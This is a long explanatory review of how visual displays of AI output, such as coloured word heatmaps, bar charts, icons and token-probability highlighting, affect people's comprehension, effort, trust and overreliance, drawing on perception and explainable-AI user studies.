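# Visual explanations of AI output: when colour coding, charts, icons and sentiment graphs help people understand

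## What visual explanations are and how their effects are measured

A visual explanation is a picture meant to help a person understand what an artificial intelligence (AI) model produced, or why. The picture can be coloured text, a bar chart, an icon or a diagram. Medical risk calculators and dashboards that sort customer reviews use such pictures, and some chatbots now draw their own charts. Most of the research comes from explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' behaviour understandable, and from data visualization, where people studied chart reading long before language models existed. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) also counts plain text as a visual explanation, because readers take it in by eye. The definition used here excludes plain text so that pictures can be compared with it.

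### One review, four displays

Suppose a sentiment model, a program that estimates how favourable a text is, labels hotel reviews as either "positive" or "negative". For the review "The room was spotless but the staff ignored us," it assigns a probability of 62% to "positive" and 38% to "negative". A designer could show this result in at least four ways.

The simplest way to present an AI's output is in a sentence, such as "This review is 62% positive." The reader gets the exact number but can't tell where it came from or that the guest had a complaint.

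The designer could instead colour the words, with green behind "spotless", red behind "ignored", and a deeper colour for a stronger influence. Readers can then see where the praise and the complaint appear in the text. But they can't work out the 62% total from the shades, so they lose it unless the designer prints it too.

A bar chart with bars at 62 and 38 keeps the proportion between the two labels but loses the words, and a little precision if the bars have no numbers.

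The last example is a green smiling face. An encoding is the rule that turns a value into something visible, and here it might be "green above 50%, red below". Under that rule, scores of 51% and 99% produce the same face. That may suit a manager who has to skim 300 reviews, but if they need to know that the staff ignore guests, they won't learn it from the icon.

The displays also differ in what they explain. A display can show the output itself (the label "positive"), the model's confidence in that output, or the reasons for it. With a two-label model, the 62% makes output and confidence easy to confuse. Some readers will take it to mean a mildly favourable review, others that the model is 62% sure the review is favourable. These claims differ, since a model could be 99% sure that a review is lukewarm. If the confidence figure is reliable, about 62 of every 100 reviews that get this score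 should turn out to be positive. Colour can also make reasons hard to tell from confidence. Green behind "spotless" could mean that the word raised the score, or that the model is sure about that part of the text. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, kept these apart in an experiment on loan applications by asking participants separately how easy the application, the AI information and the explanation were to understand.

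### Where the reasons come from

For most of these displays, a reason is a number attached to a piece of the input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a feature attribution as a list of scores that divides the credit or blame for one prediction among the input's features. In text the features are usually words or fragments of words. Many methods aim for scores that add up to the gap between the model's prediction for the input, $f(x)$, and its prediction for some reference input, $f(x')$:

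$$f(x) - f(x') = \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_n$$

Here $\phi_1$ is the score of the first word, and so on. In an invented example, the reference prediction is 50%. "Spotless" adds 30 percentage points, "ignored" subtracts 20, "but" subtracts 3 and the remaining words add 5, for a total of 62%.

A simple way to score a word is to delete it and run the model again. If the model's score drops from 62% to 35% without "spotless", the word gets 27 points. Replacing "spotless" with "clean" might lower the score only to 58%, which would give the word 4 points. Both answers are valid, but they compare the review with different things, and the designer has to pick one. Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and the choice of method seems to matter a lot in practice. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median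 rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (a correlation of 1 would mean that both methods put the features in the same order).

Single-word scores also cannot capture the joint effect of several words, as Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. "Ignored" is a complaint in this review because the staff did the ignoring, but it would be fairly harmless in "we ignored the noise".

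An explanation's scores may also misrepresent the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility as how convincing people find it. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the hotel model learned from reviews in which "staff" mostly appeared in praise, so that "staff" pushes the score up, while "spotless" hardly matters. A heatmap (a display that shows scores as colours laid over words or an image) with "spotless" in bright green would look right to almost anyone but be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction about reoffending and assumes the explanation shows the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

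Sun adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do. Experiments with readers can measure plausibility and utility but can't establish faithfulness, because the readers never see the model's computation. So a heatmap that does well in a user study could still be wrong about why the model gave its score.

### Why the format could matter

Even perfectly faithful scores have to be turned into a visual display, which a reader then has to make sense of. Labarta and colleagues divide the reader's part into perception, comprehension and interpretation. Perception can fail when a colour-blind reader can't tell the red from the green. Comprehension can fail when a reader sees both colours but doesn't know that darker means stronger. Interpretation can fail when a reader reads the colours correctly but concludes that the hotel is good, when the display was only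 about the model's score.

The best-known evidence on perception comes from Cleveland and McGill (1984). *Graphical Perception* divides graph reading into ten elementary judgments and ranks them by how accurately people make them. People judge position along a common scale most accurately, followed by position along separate scales, then length, direction and angle together, then area, then volume and curvature, and finally shading and colour saturation.

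To test part of the ranking, the researchers marked two parts of a bar chart and asked people what percentage the smaller was of the larger. Average errors were about 1.4 to 2.5 times as large when people compared lengths as when they compared positions. In a companion experiment, judging angles in a pie chart produced about twice the error of judging positions in a bar chart. Neither experiment tested area or colour, which the researchers ranked using older psychophysics (the measurement of how physical quantities look or feel to people) and their own reasoning. Their follow-up, *An experiment in graphical perception*, tested area, which came last of six judgments.

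The ranking has mostly held up, with complications. In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) removed axes and gridlines and had 105 people estimate the values of single marks on a scale from 0 to 100. After subtracting a constant that the researchers add before taking logarithms, typical errors are about 9 points for position, 11 for length, 15 for colour saturation, 19 for area and 21 for lightness. People systematically overestimated area. On the curve the researchers fitted, a square drawn at 62% of its full area would look like roughly 82%, so showing the hotel score as a growing square would make the review seem much more positive than the model's number.

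If a second hotel review scored 58%, two bars on one baseline would make the gap between 58% and 62% visible, but two shades of green probably wouldn't. Cleveland and McGill left hue off their list because hues, unlike shades, have no natural order from small to large. Red and green are therefore reasonable for telling negative from positive, but a poor guide to how negative or positive a review is.

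A picture can also help people spot something quickly, as well as read values accurately. Lee and colleagues showed people marks for a tenth of a second and asked whether one was different from the rest. People did best when the odd mark differed in area and only moderately well when it differed in length, though the researchers caution that other cues in the images may have helped with area. A big mark might therefore work better than a precise bar for finding one terrible review among 300.

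Cognitive fit theory, which the information systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed in 1991, deals with this dependence on the job. It predicts that people work faster and more accurately when the format and the task involve the same kind of information. When they don't match, the reader has to convert one into the other, which takes effort. *Decision making with visualizations* (Padilla and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment usually used to illustrate this, in which a year of bank deposits and withdrawals appeared as either a graph or a table. "Which month had the greatest difference between deposits and withdrawals?" is a spatial question and suits the graph. "How much did the customer withdraw in April?" calls for a single value and suits the table. In the hotel case, a manager who wants the exact score needs the number, one who wants to compare twelve hotels needs bars, and one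 who wants to know what annoyed the guest needs the words.

In *Cognitive Fit*, Vessey and Galletta (1991) tested 128 MBA students and found that matching the display to the task markedly improved performance on look-up questions. Later support for the theory is more mixed than its popularity suggests. In *Task-Representation Fit's Impact on Cognitive Effort*, Bačić and Henry (2018) noticed that researchers kept citing effort as the reason fit helps without measuring it, so they measured it in 68 people. Fit changed effort only on the more complex tasks, and effort affected people's speed but not their accuracy.

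The theory also doesn't account for size. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, taught people to classify approaching vehicles as hostile or not, using a short decision tree, a complete decision tree or a risk table. All three give the same answers. People learned the short tree faster, applied it more accurately under time pressure and remembered it better than either alternative. Both trees are the same kind of picture, so a match between picture and task can't explain why people did better with the short one.

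Wang, Dai and Jin (2026), in *Task-Driven Explanation Strategies*, applied the idea of fit to AI explanations. Explanations that showed examples helped with decisions, and explanations that pointed to features helped with creative tasks. The study compared what explanations contain more than how they look, but it gives some reason to doubt that any one kind of explanation is best for every task.

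### What researchers measure

Understanding has at least two meanings in this literature. People show objective comprehension by answering questions that have right and wrong answers. The questions can be about the display ("Which word lowered the score most?") or the model ("What would the model have predicted if the room had been dirty?"). *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists these as separate properties, which makes sense because someone could read every colour correctly and still be unable to predict the model's next output.

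Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study in which people tuned an egg-cooking machine with AI advice, measured it by asking them to rate their agreement with the statement "I was able to understand the AI recommendations for cooking the egg" on a five-point scale. It also counted how many attempts people needed to succeed. Some studies rely on people's own reports, such as *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), which examines perceived understanding and perceived trust. Those reports can be very inaccurate. Labarta and colleagues tested 455 people on heatmaps laid over images and found that average accuracy was 51%, while average confidence was 73%.

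Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a quick answer may mean that the chart was clear or that the reader barely looked at it.

Cognitive effort is the mental work that a display requires. The standard questionnaire for measuring it is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which has six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, success at the task, and frustration. One question in the version in *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) is "How much mental and perceptual activity is required?" Physical demand has little relevance to a bar chart, and people may not be good judges of their own effort, so researchers have looked for less direct measures.

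One of these is a second task. Bancilhon, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, showed people four dots on a three-by-three grid for 850 milliseconds and asked them to remember the pattern while working out a probability from text, a picture or both. The more mental capacity a format takes up, the more performance should fall when readers also have to remember the dots. The team also tested working memory, the amount of information people can keep in mind at once, because the best format for a reader may depend on it.

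Bodily measures include pupil size, electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, and fNIRS, which uses near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the brain. Wang and colleagues used EEG. Bancilhon and colleagues consider such measures effective but too intrusive for everyday settings. They cite an fNIRS study that found no difference in mental load between bar charts and pie charts, although the ranking of encodings might suggest one.

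Researchers can estimate the effort of reading a chart before anyone looks at it. In *COGAM* (2020), Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues counted "visual chunks", the pieces into which the eye breaks a graph. A curve with three turning points has four chunks. They then used reading times to work out how much a straight line or a single bar should count relative to a piece of curve.

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people directly. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) uses a three-item scale with statements such as "I could trust the AI tool". Reliance is behaviour, and it becomes overreliance when people accept the model's output even though it is wrong. A high rate of agreement with the model can hide overreliance. If the hotel model mislabels 5 of 20 reviews, a reader who accepts all 15 correct labels and 4 of the wrong ones agrees with it 95% of the time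 but has an overreliance rate of 80%.

Measuring agreement alone has another flaw, because people may agree with a model without relying on it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) therefore uses the switch fraction, which is how often people whose first answer differs from the AI's advice adopt that advice after seeing it. Separate scores measure whether people know when to switch and when to keep their own answer. Explanations don't automatically help people make that choice. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 participants, in which people who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, including the incorrect ones.

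### When the favourite display does worst

These measures can give conflicting results for the same display. In an invented experiment, 400 people each use one of the four hotel displays, 100 to a display, and then choose a favourite after seeing all four.

| Display | Chose it as favourite | "I understood the result" (1–7) | Correct about the score | Correct about the reasons | Seconds per review | Accepted wrong labels |
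|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 11% | 5.1 | 94% | 21% | 6 | 35% |
| Coloured words | 26% | 5.4 | 30% | 81% | 11 | 44% |
| Bar chart | 22% | 5.3 | 88% | 20% | 7 | 38% |
| Green icon | 41% | 6.2 | 18% | 17% | 2 | 61% |

The icon scores highest by a wide margin on preference, perceived understanding and speed, but its readers also know the least and accept the most mistakes. I wouldn't call them irrational, because the icon is easy to understand and there is very little in it to get wrong. They understood "good review", but the quiz covered more than that.

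The sentence, the coloured words and the bar chart all average between 54% and 58% across the two kinds of quiz question, but the coloured words are far ahead on questions about reasons and far behind on questions about the score. A sound experiment would therefore favour the sentence if it asked only about the score, and the coloured words if it asked only about reasons.

Experiments have also found that the displays people like are not always the ones they perform best with. Padilla and colleagues describe a study in which novices preferred realistic-looking weather maps, even though these slowed them down and drew their attention to irrelevant detail. Professional meteorologists had the same bias. In Vessey and Galletta's study, students preferred tables to graphs. Vessey and Galletta advised designers to identify and support the tasks people have to do, because giving individual managers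 the displays they wanted would not have a large effect on how well they solved problems.

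## Colouring the words that influenced a decision

Colour is the usual way to show which words mattered to a model that reads text. An attribution method scores each word, the software scales the scores, and a colour rule turns each scaled score into a stronger or weaker colour. The reader then judges from the colour how much the word mattered. Each of these four steps can change how important a word seems, even though the display looks almost self-explanatory.

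### From a score to a colour

Attribution methods can favour certain words or positions regardless of what the model has learned. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two language models on material with nothing to learn, such as strings of 20 full stops and commas in random order with random labels. An unbiased method would have ranked each position, and each symbol, highest about equally often. In one of the models, a simple method that measures how sensitive the output is to each input ranked the start of the string highest far too often. A more elaborate method, integrated gradients, favoured full stops over commas. Some of this bias comes from the models and their random starting points, not the scoring methods. A heatmap made from such scores could colour the first word deeply for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

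Scaling determines what full colour means. In one experiment in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, no score was above 0.405, so Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) divided every score by 0.405 to use the whole colour range. The deepest colour therefore stood for 0.405, not 1. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) drops the shades in its example pictures and marks only the top 10% of words, for readability.

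The invented scores for the hotel review show how much this choice matters. Suppose the largest score in the whole collection of reviews is 60 points.

| Word | Score | Strength if scaled to this review | Strength if scaled to all reviews | Top 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spotless | +30 | 1.00 | 0.50 | marked |
| ignored | −20 | 0.67 | 0.33 | unmarked |
| but | −3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | unmarked |

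Scaling colour strength within each review makes its words easy to tell apart, but the manager cannot compare colours between reviews, because every review has one word at full strength. Scaling across the whole collection allows that comparison but leaves many reviews pale. The 10% rule marks only one word in this nine-word review and leaves the complaint uncoloured.

### How readers judge the colours

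In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read such colours as intended. They showed 50 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) 150 short sentences from English reviews, with shading behind the words that ran from white at 0 to pure red at 1. The crowdworkers rated how important they thought one randomly chosen word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers analysed 7,442 of the 7,500 ratings after dropping very long words and very slow answers.

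The researchers drew the colour strengths at random, separately for each participant, rather than taking them from a model, so a long word was no more likely to be deep red than a short one. If equally red words still got different ratings, the difference had to come from the readers. The design can show that people read the same red differently on different words, but it can't show which reading is correct, because there were no correct ratings to compare against.

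To separate the influences, the researchers fitted a generalized additive mixed model, a statistical model that adds up a curve for each factor. In simplified form:

$$\text{perceived importance} = f_1(\text{colour strength}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + \text{the person's own tendency}$$

The curves can bend, so an effect may rise and then fall. The last term allows for people who give everything high marks. The full model also includes interactions, such as word length mattering more at some colour strengths than at others.

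Colour strength had by far the largest effect, so people did broadly understand the display. But several things that should have been irrelevant also moved the ratings:

- **Word length.** Ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the rise comes from area, since a longer word has a bigger coloured box behind it.
- **Sentence length.** The same red earned a lower rating in a longer sentence. The researchers' explanation is that more words bring more shades, which makes people reluctant to give any one word the top mark.
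- **Sentiment.** Strongly positive and strongly negative words got higher ratings than mild ones. People seem to have mixed up what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them.
- **Rank and order.** A word got a lower rating if others in its sentence were redder, and ratings crept up over the course of the 150 sentences.

Participants' comments make the sentiment effect more plausible. One participant couldn't see why a full stop would matter and gave it a 3, despite noticing that it was red. Such reactions could make heatmaps less useful for catching a model's mistakes. If the hotel model relied on "staff" for a bad reason, a deep colour on that word would be a clue to the mistake, but readers might discount it because the word seems unimportant.

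The area a word's colour covers could mislead readers about its score. If the amount of colour is the number of letters times the strength, a 12-letter word at strength 0.3 has 3.6 units of colour and a 3-letter word at strength 0.6 has 1.8. The long word has twice as much colour despite having half the score. This formula is an illustration and was not fitted to data. Real readers respond in a more complicated way, as the drop in ratings after eight letters shows.

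### Which effects came back

Schuff and colleagues ran two more experiments because random colours might have encouraged people to rely on their own opinions, and because English reviews are only one kind of text. In one, 25 German speakers gave 3,750 ratings of German sentences, supposedly from a fact-checking model. In the other, 60 new participants gave 9,000 ratings of English reviews with real scores from integrated gradients. A third of those ratings were for ordinary heatmaps, and the rest tested two remedies.

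| Did it affect ratings of ordinary heatmaps? | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, real scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour strength | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no |
| Order in the experiment | yes | yes | no |
| Rank within the sentence | yes | no | yes |
| Sentiment | yes | not tested | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes |
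| Position, capitals, grammatical role | no | yes | no |

Word length is the only distortion that appeared every time, although in German its effect levelled off at about 15 letters, perhaps because German words are longer. The evidence for the sentiment effect comes from a single experiment. With real scores, emotional words tend to be deeply coloured anyway, which may make the effect harder to isolate. In German, writing a word entirely in capitals raised its rating by roughly one point on the seven-point scale, though with a wide margin of error.

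A year later, Jacovi and colleagues found the word-length effect again in 150 sentences from Wikipedia. They used random scores in one experiment and scores from SHAP, a widely used attribution method, in another. Order, capitals and grammatical role also had an effect.

### Corrected colours and bars

The 60 participants in the real-scores experiment each saw 50 sentences as an ordinary heatmap, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with a bar for each word.

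The correction used the statistical model from the first experiment to predict how important a word would seem, given its colour strength $s$ and its other properties $x$ (length, sentiment and so on). It compared this with the prediction for the same strength in a neutral reference case:

$$b = u(s, x) - u(s, x_{\text{ref}})$$

The software lightens a word's colour if $b$ is positive, because readers will probably overrate the word, and deepens it if $b$ is negative. Changing one word's colour also changes how the others rank, so the software goes through the sentence many times. This removed all the predicted distortion in "Horrible service." and 84% of it in "I remain unhappy."

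Those percentages are the model's predictions, and the correction worked less well with real readers. With corrected colours, their ratings no longer drifted over the experiment. But the drift with the ordinary heatmap wasn't statistically significant in this experiment, so there may have been little to fix. Word length still distorted the ratings about as much as before, though in a different way. The choice of reference case may have contributed, because its word length was 24.6 letters and the researchers had excluded words of 20 letters or more before fitting the model.

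The bars worked better on word length. Each bar had its own area with a fixed top and bottom, so a long word got no more ink than a short one, and length no longer had an effect. Schuff and colleagues expected the fixed scale to also stop people judging words relative to their neighbours, but a word's rank still influenced their judgements. Most of the other effects remained with both remedies.

Readers may prefer background colour to bars, however. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts sorted 1,000 research articles by type of study with a model's help. The abstracts had background colour, darker or lighter text, a bar under each word, or no marking. For systematic reviews, the experts rated the highlighted words' helpfulness at 2.58 out of 5 with background colour and 1.75 with bars. Background colour also had the lowest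 average mental demand, at 37 out of 100, against 49 for bars and 46 for unmarked text. Five people are too few to settle which marking readers prefer, and their scores varied widely.

None of the displays impressed these experts much, but they rated the model's plain probability above 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. The displays may have done poorly because of the scores behind them, which were averages of the model's attention weights. These weights govern how much the model draws on each word when it processes the others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) notes that researchers have found such averages unreliable as a measure of influence.

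### When single words are the wrong unit

The colour of one word can change how important people think the next word is. Jacovi and colleagues analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores, and found two opposite effects. In the random-score experiment, when a word formed a phrase with the word on its left, as "York" does with "New", its rating moved towards its neighbour's. A deep colour on "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important. When the two words didn't form a phrase, the rating moved away, so a pale word seemed even less important beside a dark one.

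The pattern wasn't stable. With SHAP scores, the word on the right within a phrase had the influence, and the direction of that influence depended on how strongly the rated word was coloured. The researchers call their study a proof of existence for a common kind of display, which seems fair. The results are a reason to test colouring whole phrases, but they don't give designers a correction to apply.

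Sometimes the reason for a decision isn't in any particular word or phrase. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare a red and green heatmap with a written list of reasons, both explaining why a system had called a product review real or fake. The written reasons could describe contradictions, such as a reviewer saying the product was a Christmas gift for a daughter and then a birthday gift for a son. On a scale from −2 (heatmap much better) to +2 (written reasons much better), the average was 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 0.83 for mental effort.

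The result is lopsided, but it measures preference, not objective comprehension. Ratings of satisfaction and understandability were almost perfectly correlated, so people were probably reporting one overall preference several times. The comparison also favoured the written reasons, because the researchers based them on what people had said in interviews about spotting fake reviews and prompted a language model to be convincing. The same prompts had the model judge each review itself, so its reasons may not match what the original classifier computed.

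Naveed and colleagues limit their conclusion to fake reviews, where real and fake examples use much the same vocabulary. They expect heatmaps to work better in sentiment analysis, where words like "spotless" carry much of the meaning. Some participants wanted both formats, and one asked for "a short note next to the highlights" explaining why those words mattered.

### Choosing the colours

A one-directional colour scale, such as white to red, shows how much a word mattered but not which way it influenced the decision, so "spotless" and "ignored" would both be red. A two-directional scale has a neutral colour at zero and a different hue on each side, which suits scores that can be positive or negative. *Revisiting Categorical Color Perception in Scatterplots* (2024) cites earlier research that found people perceive patterns in heatmaps more reliably with two-directional scales.

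The colours for positive and negative scores of the same size need to be equally light. *Good Colour Maps* (2015) points out that a screen's pure red has a lightness of 53 and its pure blue only 32, on a scale from 0 for black to 100 for white. If a designer uses those colours for +20 and −20, the blue word will be darker and may look more important, though the scores are the same size. The guide also warns that an abrupt switch from lightening to darkening at the white midpoint can make people see a feature that isn't in the data.

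*Worldwide prevalence of red-green color deficiency* (2012) reports that about 8% of men and 0.4% of women of European descent have an inherited difficulty telling red from green, as do between 4% and 6.5% of Chinese and Japanese men. In a group of 100 European readers, half of them men, that would be about four people. They might see that both "spotless" and "ignored" mattered without being able to tell praise from complaint. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, says in *Understanding SC 1.4.1 Use of Color (Level A)* that colour must not be the only visual means of conveying information. A plus or minus sign beside each coloured word would meet that requirement.

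Changing the palette may not be enough. Labarta and colleagues tested this in March 2025 as part of their work on CUE, a model of how people perceive, comprehend and interpret explanations. CUE pairs each stage with a property of the display: legibility (how clearly people can make out its parts), readability (how easily they can process them) and interpretability (how well it supports reasoning about the model). The reader's goals and knowledge also matter at each stage. CUE predicts that poor legibility will cause problems with comprehension and interpretation.

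Of the 455 participants, 78 reported a visual impairment, and 55 of those reported colour blindness. Each person looked at 16 heatmaps laid over photographs and judged whether an image classifier had been right. Everyone saw three colour scales: blue-white-red, a softer blue-to-red scale called Coolwarm, and Cividis, a blue-to-yellow scale designed for people with colour-vision deficiency.

Participants with impairments reported less confidence, more effort and lower efficiency than the others. The size of each gap is given by $r$, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that everyone without an impairment gave more favourable ratings than everyone with one. For efficiency, the gap was wider with Cividis, the accessible palette (0.52), than with plain blue-white-red (0.25), and widest with Coolwarm (0.69). If one person from each group rated the Cividis heatmaps, the person without an impairment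 would give the higher efficiency rating about 76% of the time, ignoring ties.

That ranking of palettes is less reliable than it appears. The paper lists the same 377 and 78 people for every comparison. With the same group sizes, a larger gap should come with a smaller p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups didn't really differ). But for confidence, Cividis has both the larger gap (0.46, against 0.30 for blue-white-red) and the larger p-value (0.0016, against less than 0.0001). The Cividis figures probably come from fewer people than the paper states.

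Labarta and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the palettes and concluded that colour affects how people experience an explanation but not how well they perform with it. But people did barely better than chance, so the task was too hard to show whether a better palette would help. The study also used images, so its results may not apply to coloured words.

Readers also already associate colours with meanings. On the Chinese stock market, red means a rise in price and green means a fall (Zhang and Han, 2014). A Chinese investor reading a heatmap of financial news could take red words for good news when the designer meant bad news.

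In *Do we feel colours?*, Jonauskaite and Mohr (2025) reviewed 132 articles on colour and emotion and found that people tend to associate light colours with positive emotions and dark colours with negative ones. The articles covered 42,266 participants in 64 countries, according to the Psychonomic Society's *Color me impressed!*. Many heatmaps use darker colours for stronger influence, so the word that contributed most to a review being classified as positive may be shown in the darkest green. Jonauskaite and Mohr's article isn't about heatmaps, and a clear legend may be enough to override the association.

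## Colouring a chatbot's answer to show confidence or evidence

Colour on a chatbot's answer usually marks the parts that readers should doubt, or the facts that support a statement. It is useful if readers catch more mistakes without rejecting more correct statements.

### Where the colour comes from

The most readily available signal is probability. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one), and it gives every possible next token a probability. Software can record the probability of each token that the model picked and put a darker colour behind the less probable ones. For words made of several tokens, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, average the logarithms of the probabilities and turn the result into an uncertainty score:

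$$u(\text{word}) = 1 - \exp\left(\frac{\ln p_1 + \dots + \ln p_k}{k}\right)$$

A word whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 gets a score of 0.29.

Many designs use cut-offs instead of continuous shades, and the cut-offs differ. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, coloured figures green if their probability was above 50% and red otherwise. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used pink below about 61% and red below about 37%. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, highlighted pieces of code with a probability below 69.4%. A token with a probability of 55% would be green in the search tool, pink in Bo and colleagues' study and highlighted as uncertain in the code.

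Developers can also score a whole claim or answer. They can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, see whether the claim recurs across several generated answers, or have a model compare each sentence with source documents. Readers can check a claim more easily than a single word like "is".

Colour can also link an answer to facts in the question, without using a confidence score. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Highlighted Chain of Thought, in which the model repeats the question with tags around its key facts, then writes out its reasoning with matching tags around the statements that use them. Software turns the tags into colours, so a reader can trace a number in the answer back to the question. The reader still has to check whether the model used the number correctly.

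### An improbable word may still be true

Suppose a model summarising the hotel review could call the room "spotless", "immaculate" or "very clean", with a probability of about a third for each. All three are accurate, but a 50% cut-off would colour whichever one it chose red. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the same problem in code. A programmer can give a new variable almost any name, so any one name is improbable, and there may be several correct ways to write a function.

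The opposite mistake, showing a false claim as confident, is probably worse for readers. A model can give a high probability to something false, and asking it again doesn't necessarily reveal the error. *SpanUQ* (2026), which scores uncertainty in short stretches of text, reports that uncertainty scores based on consistency are lowest for confident falsehoods that the model repeats in every answer.

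Vasconcelos and colleagues tested how much this matters with 30 programmers. Each programmer tried to fix three flawed pieces of code, with up to ten minutes for each piece. One piece had no highlights, one had the improbable tokens highlighted, and one had highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to change. The researchers chose those tokens by asking other programmers to fix the same code and highlighting whatever at least four out of six had edited.

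The improbable tokens included correct words such as "class" and "return", while a wrong function name went unmarked. Participants took 9.6 minutes on average with improbable tokens highlighted, 9.3 with no highlights and 8.6 with likely edits highlighted. They changed 26% of the highlighted improbable tokens and 65% of the tokens highlighted as likely edits. Accuracy didn't differ significantly. The likely-edit highlights were close to an answer key because they came from people who had already repaired the same code, so the experiment mostly shows that highlights help when they mark real errors, and doesn't provide a way to find errors in new code.

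### Red figures as a prompt to check

Colouring figures by probability can still work well when the wrong figures happen to have low probability. In their second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues asked 120 people to compare pairs of sport utility vehicles and pick the one with more cargo space for its length. Everyone used a search tool built on GPT-3 that answered in sentences. They were randomly assigned to see plain answers, answers with figures coloured red and green, or answers with only the red colouring.

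The first two comparisons were easy for the tool, and accuracy was high in all three groups. In the third comparison, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement to which it had assigned a low probability.

| Display | Correct on the third comparison | Rated reliability (1–5) | Rated experience (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Red and green figures | 58% | 4.0 | 3.7 |
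| Red figures only | 53% | 3.8 | 3.9 |

Both kinds of colouring roughly doubled accuracy, and the differences in ratings weren't statistically significant. The search logs show that colour improved accuracy by prompting follow-up questions. Among people who put the whole comparison into their first query, 15 of 31 with colour asked a meaningful follow-up question in the third comparison, compared with 2 of 19 with plain text. In the second comparison, where the answers were mostly right, only 5 of 24 people with colour followed up, so they weren't double-checking everything.

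However, the experiment's design favoured the colouring. The researchers had given the model the true measurements for everything except the first query, so people who asked again could get the right figure. A real chatbot might repeat its mistake, and the repeated mistake might be coloured green.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 numbers, 10 of which are wrong, and the software marks 8 of the wrong numbers and 9 of the right ones in red. Only 8 of the 17 red numbers, or about half, would be wrong.

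| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 9 | 17 | 47% |
| Unmarked | 2 | 81 | 83 | 2.4% |

A reader who looks up the 17 red figures will find 8 of the 10 mistakes, while looking up 17 figures at random would find fewer than two on average. But a reader who takes red to mean "wrong" and unmarked text to be verified will throw away nine correct figures and keep two mistakes.

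The share of red figures that are wrong also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If a better model got only 10 figures in 1,000 wrong, and the software still marked 80% of the wrong figures and 10% of the right ones, 8 of the 107 red figures would be wrong, or about 7%. Readers would then have some reason to ignore red, even though the software distinguished wrong figures from right ones as well as before.

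### Trust that shifts for right and wrong answers alike

Colour can change how much people trust an answer without helping them tell a good answer from a bad one. In a study by Villavicencio and colleagues, published in June 2026, 192 people without medical jobs each answered eight difficult medical questions. They saw answers that an AI model had written in advance, half of which were wrong, and could follow links in those answers or search the web.

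Each person saw one of four displays: plain text, words shaded red by token probability, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or a red bar with one score for the whole answer. For the diagram and the bar, the researchers had asked the model to state its own uncertainty.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
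| Shaded words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |
| Scored steps | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |

Shading words significantly increased people's agreement with the AI, which is surprising because the shading was meant to show uncertainty. The scored steps and the single score left agreement about the same but made people less confident in their own answers. Neither accuracy nor people's confidence in the AI's answers differed significantly between the displays.

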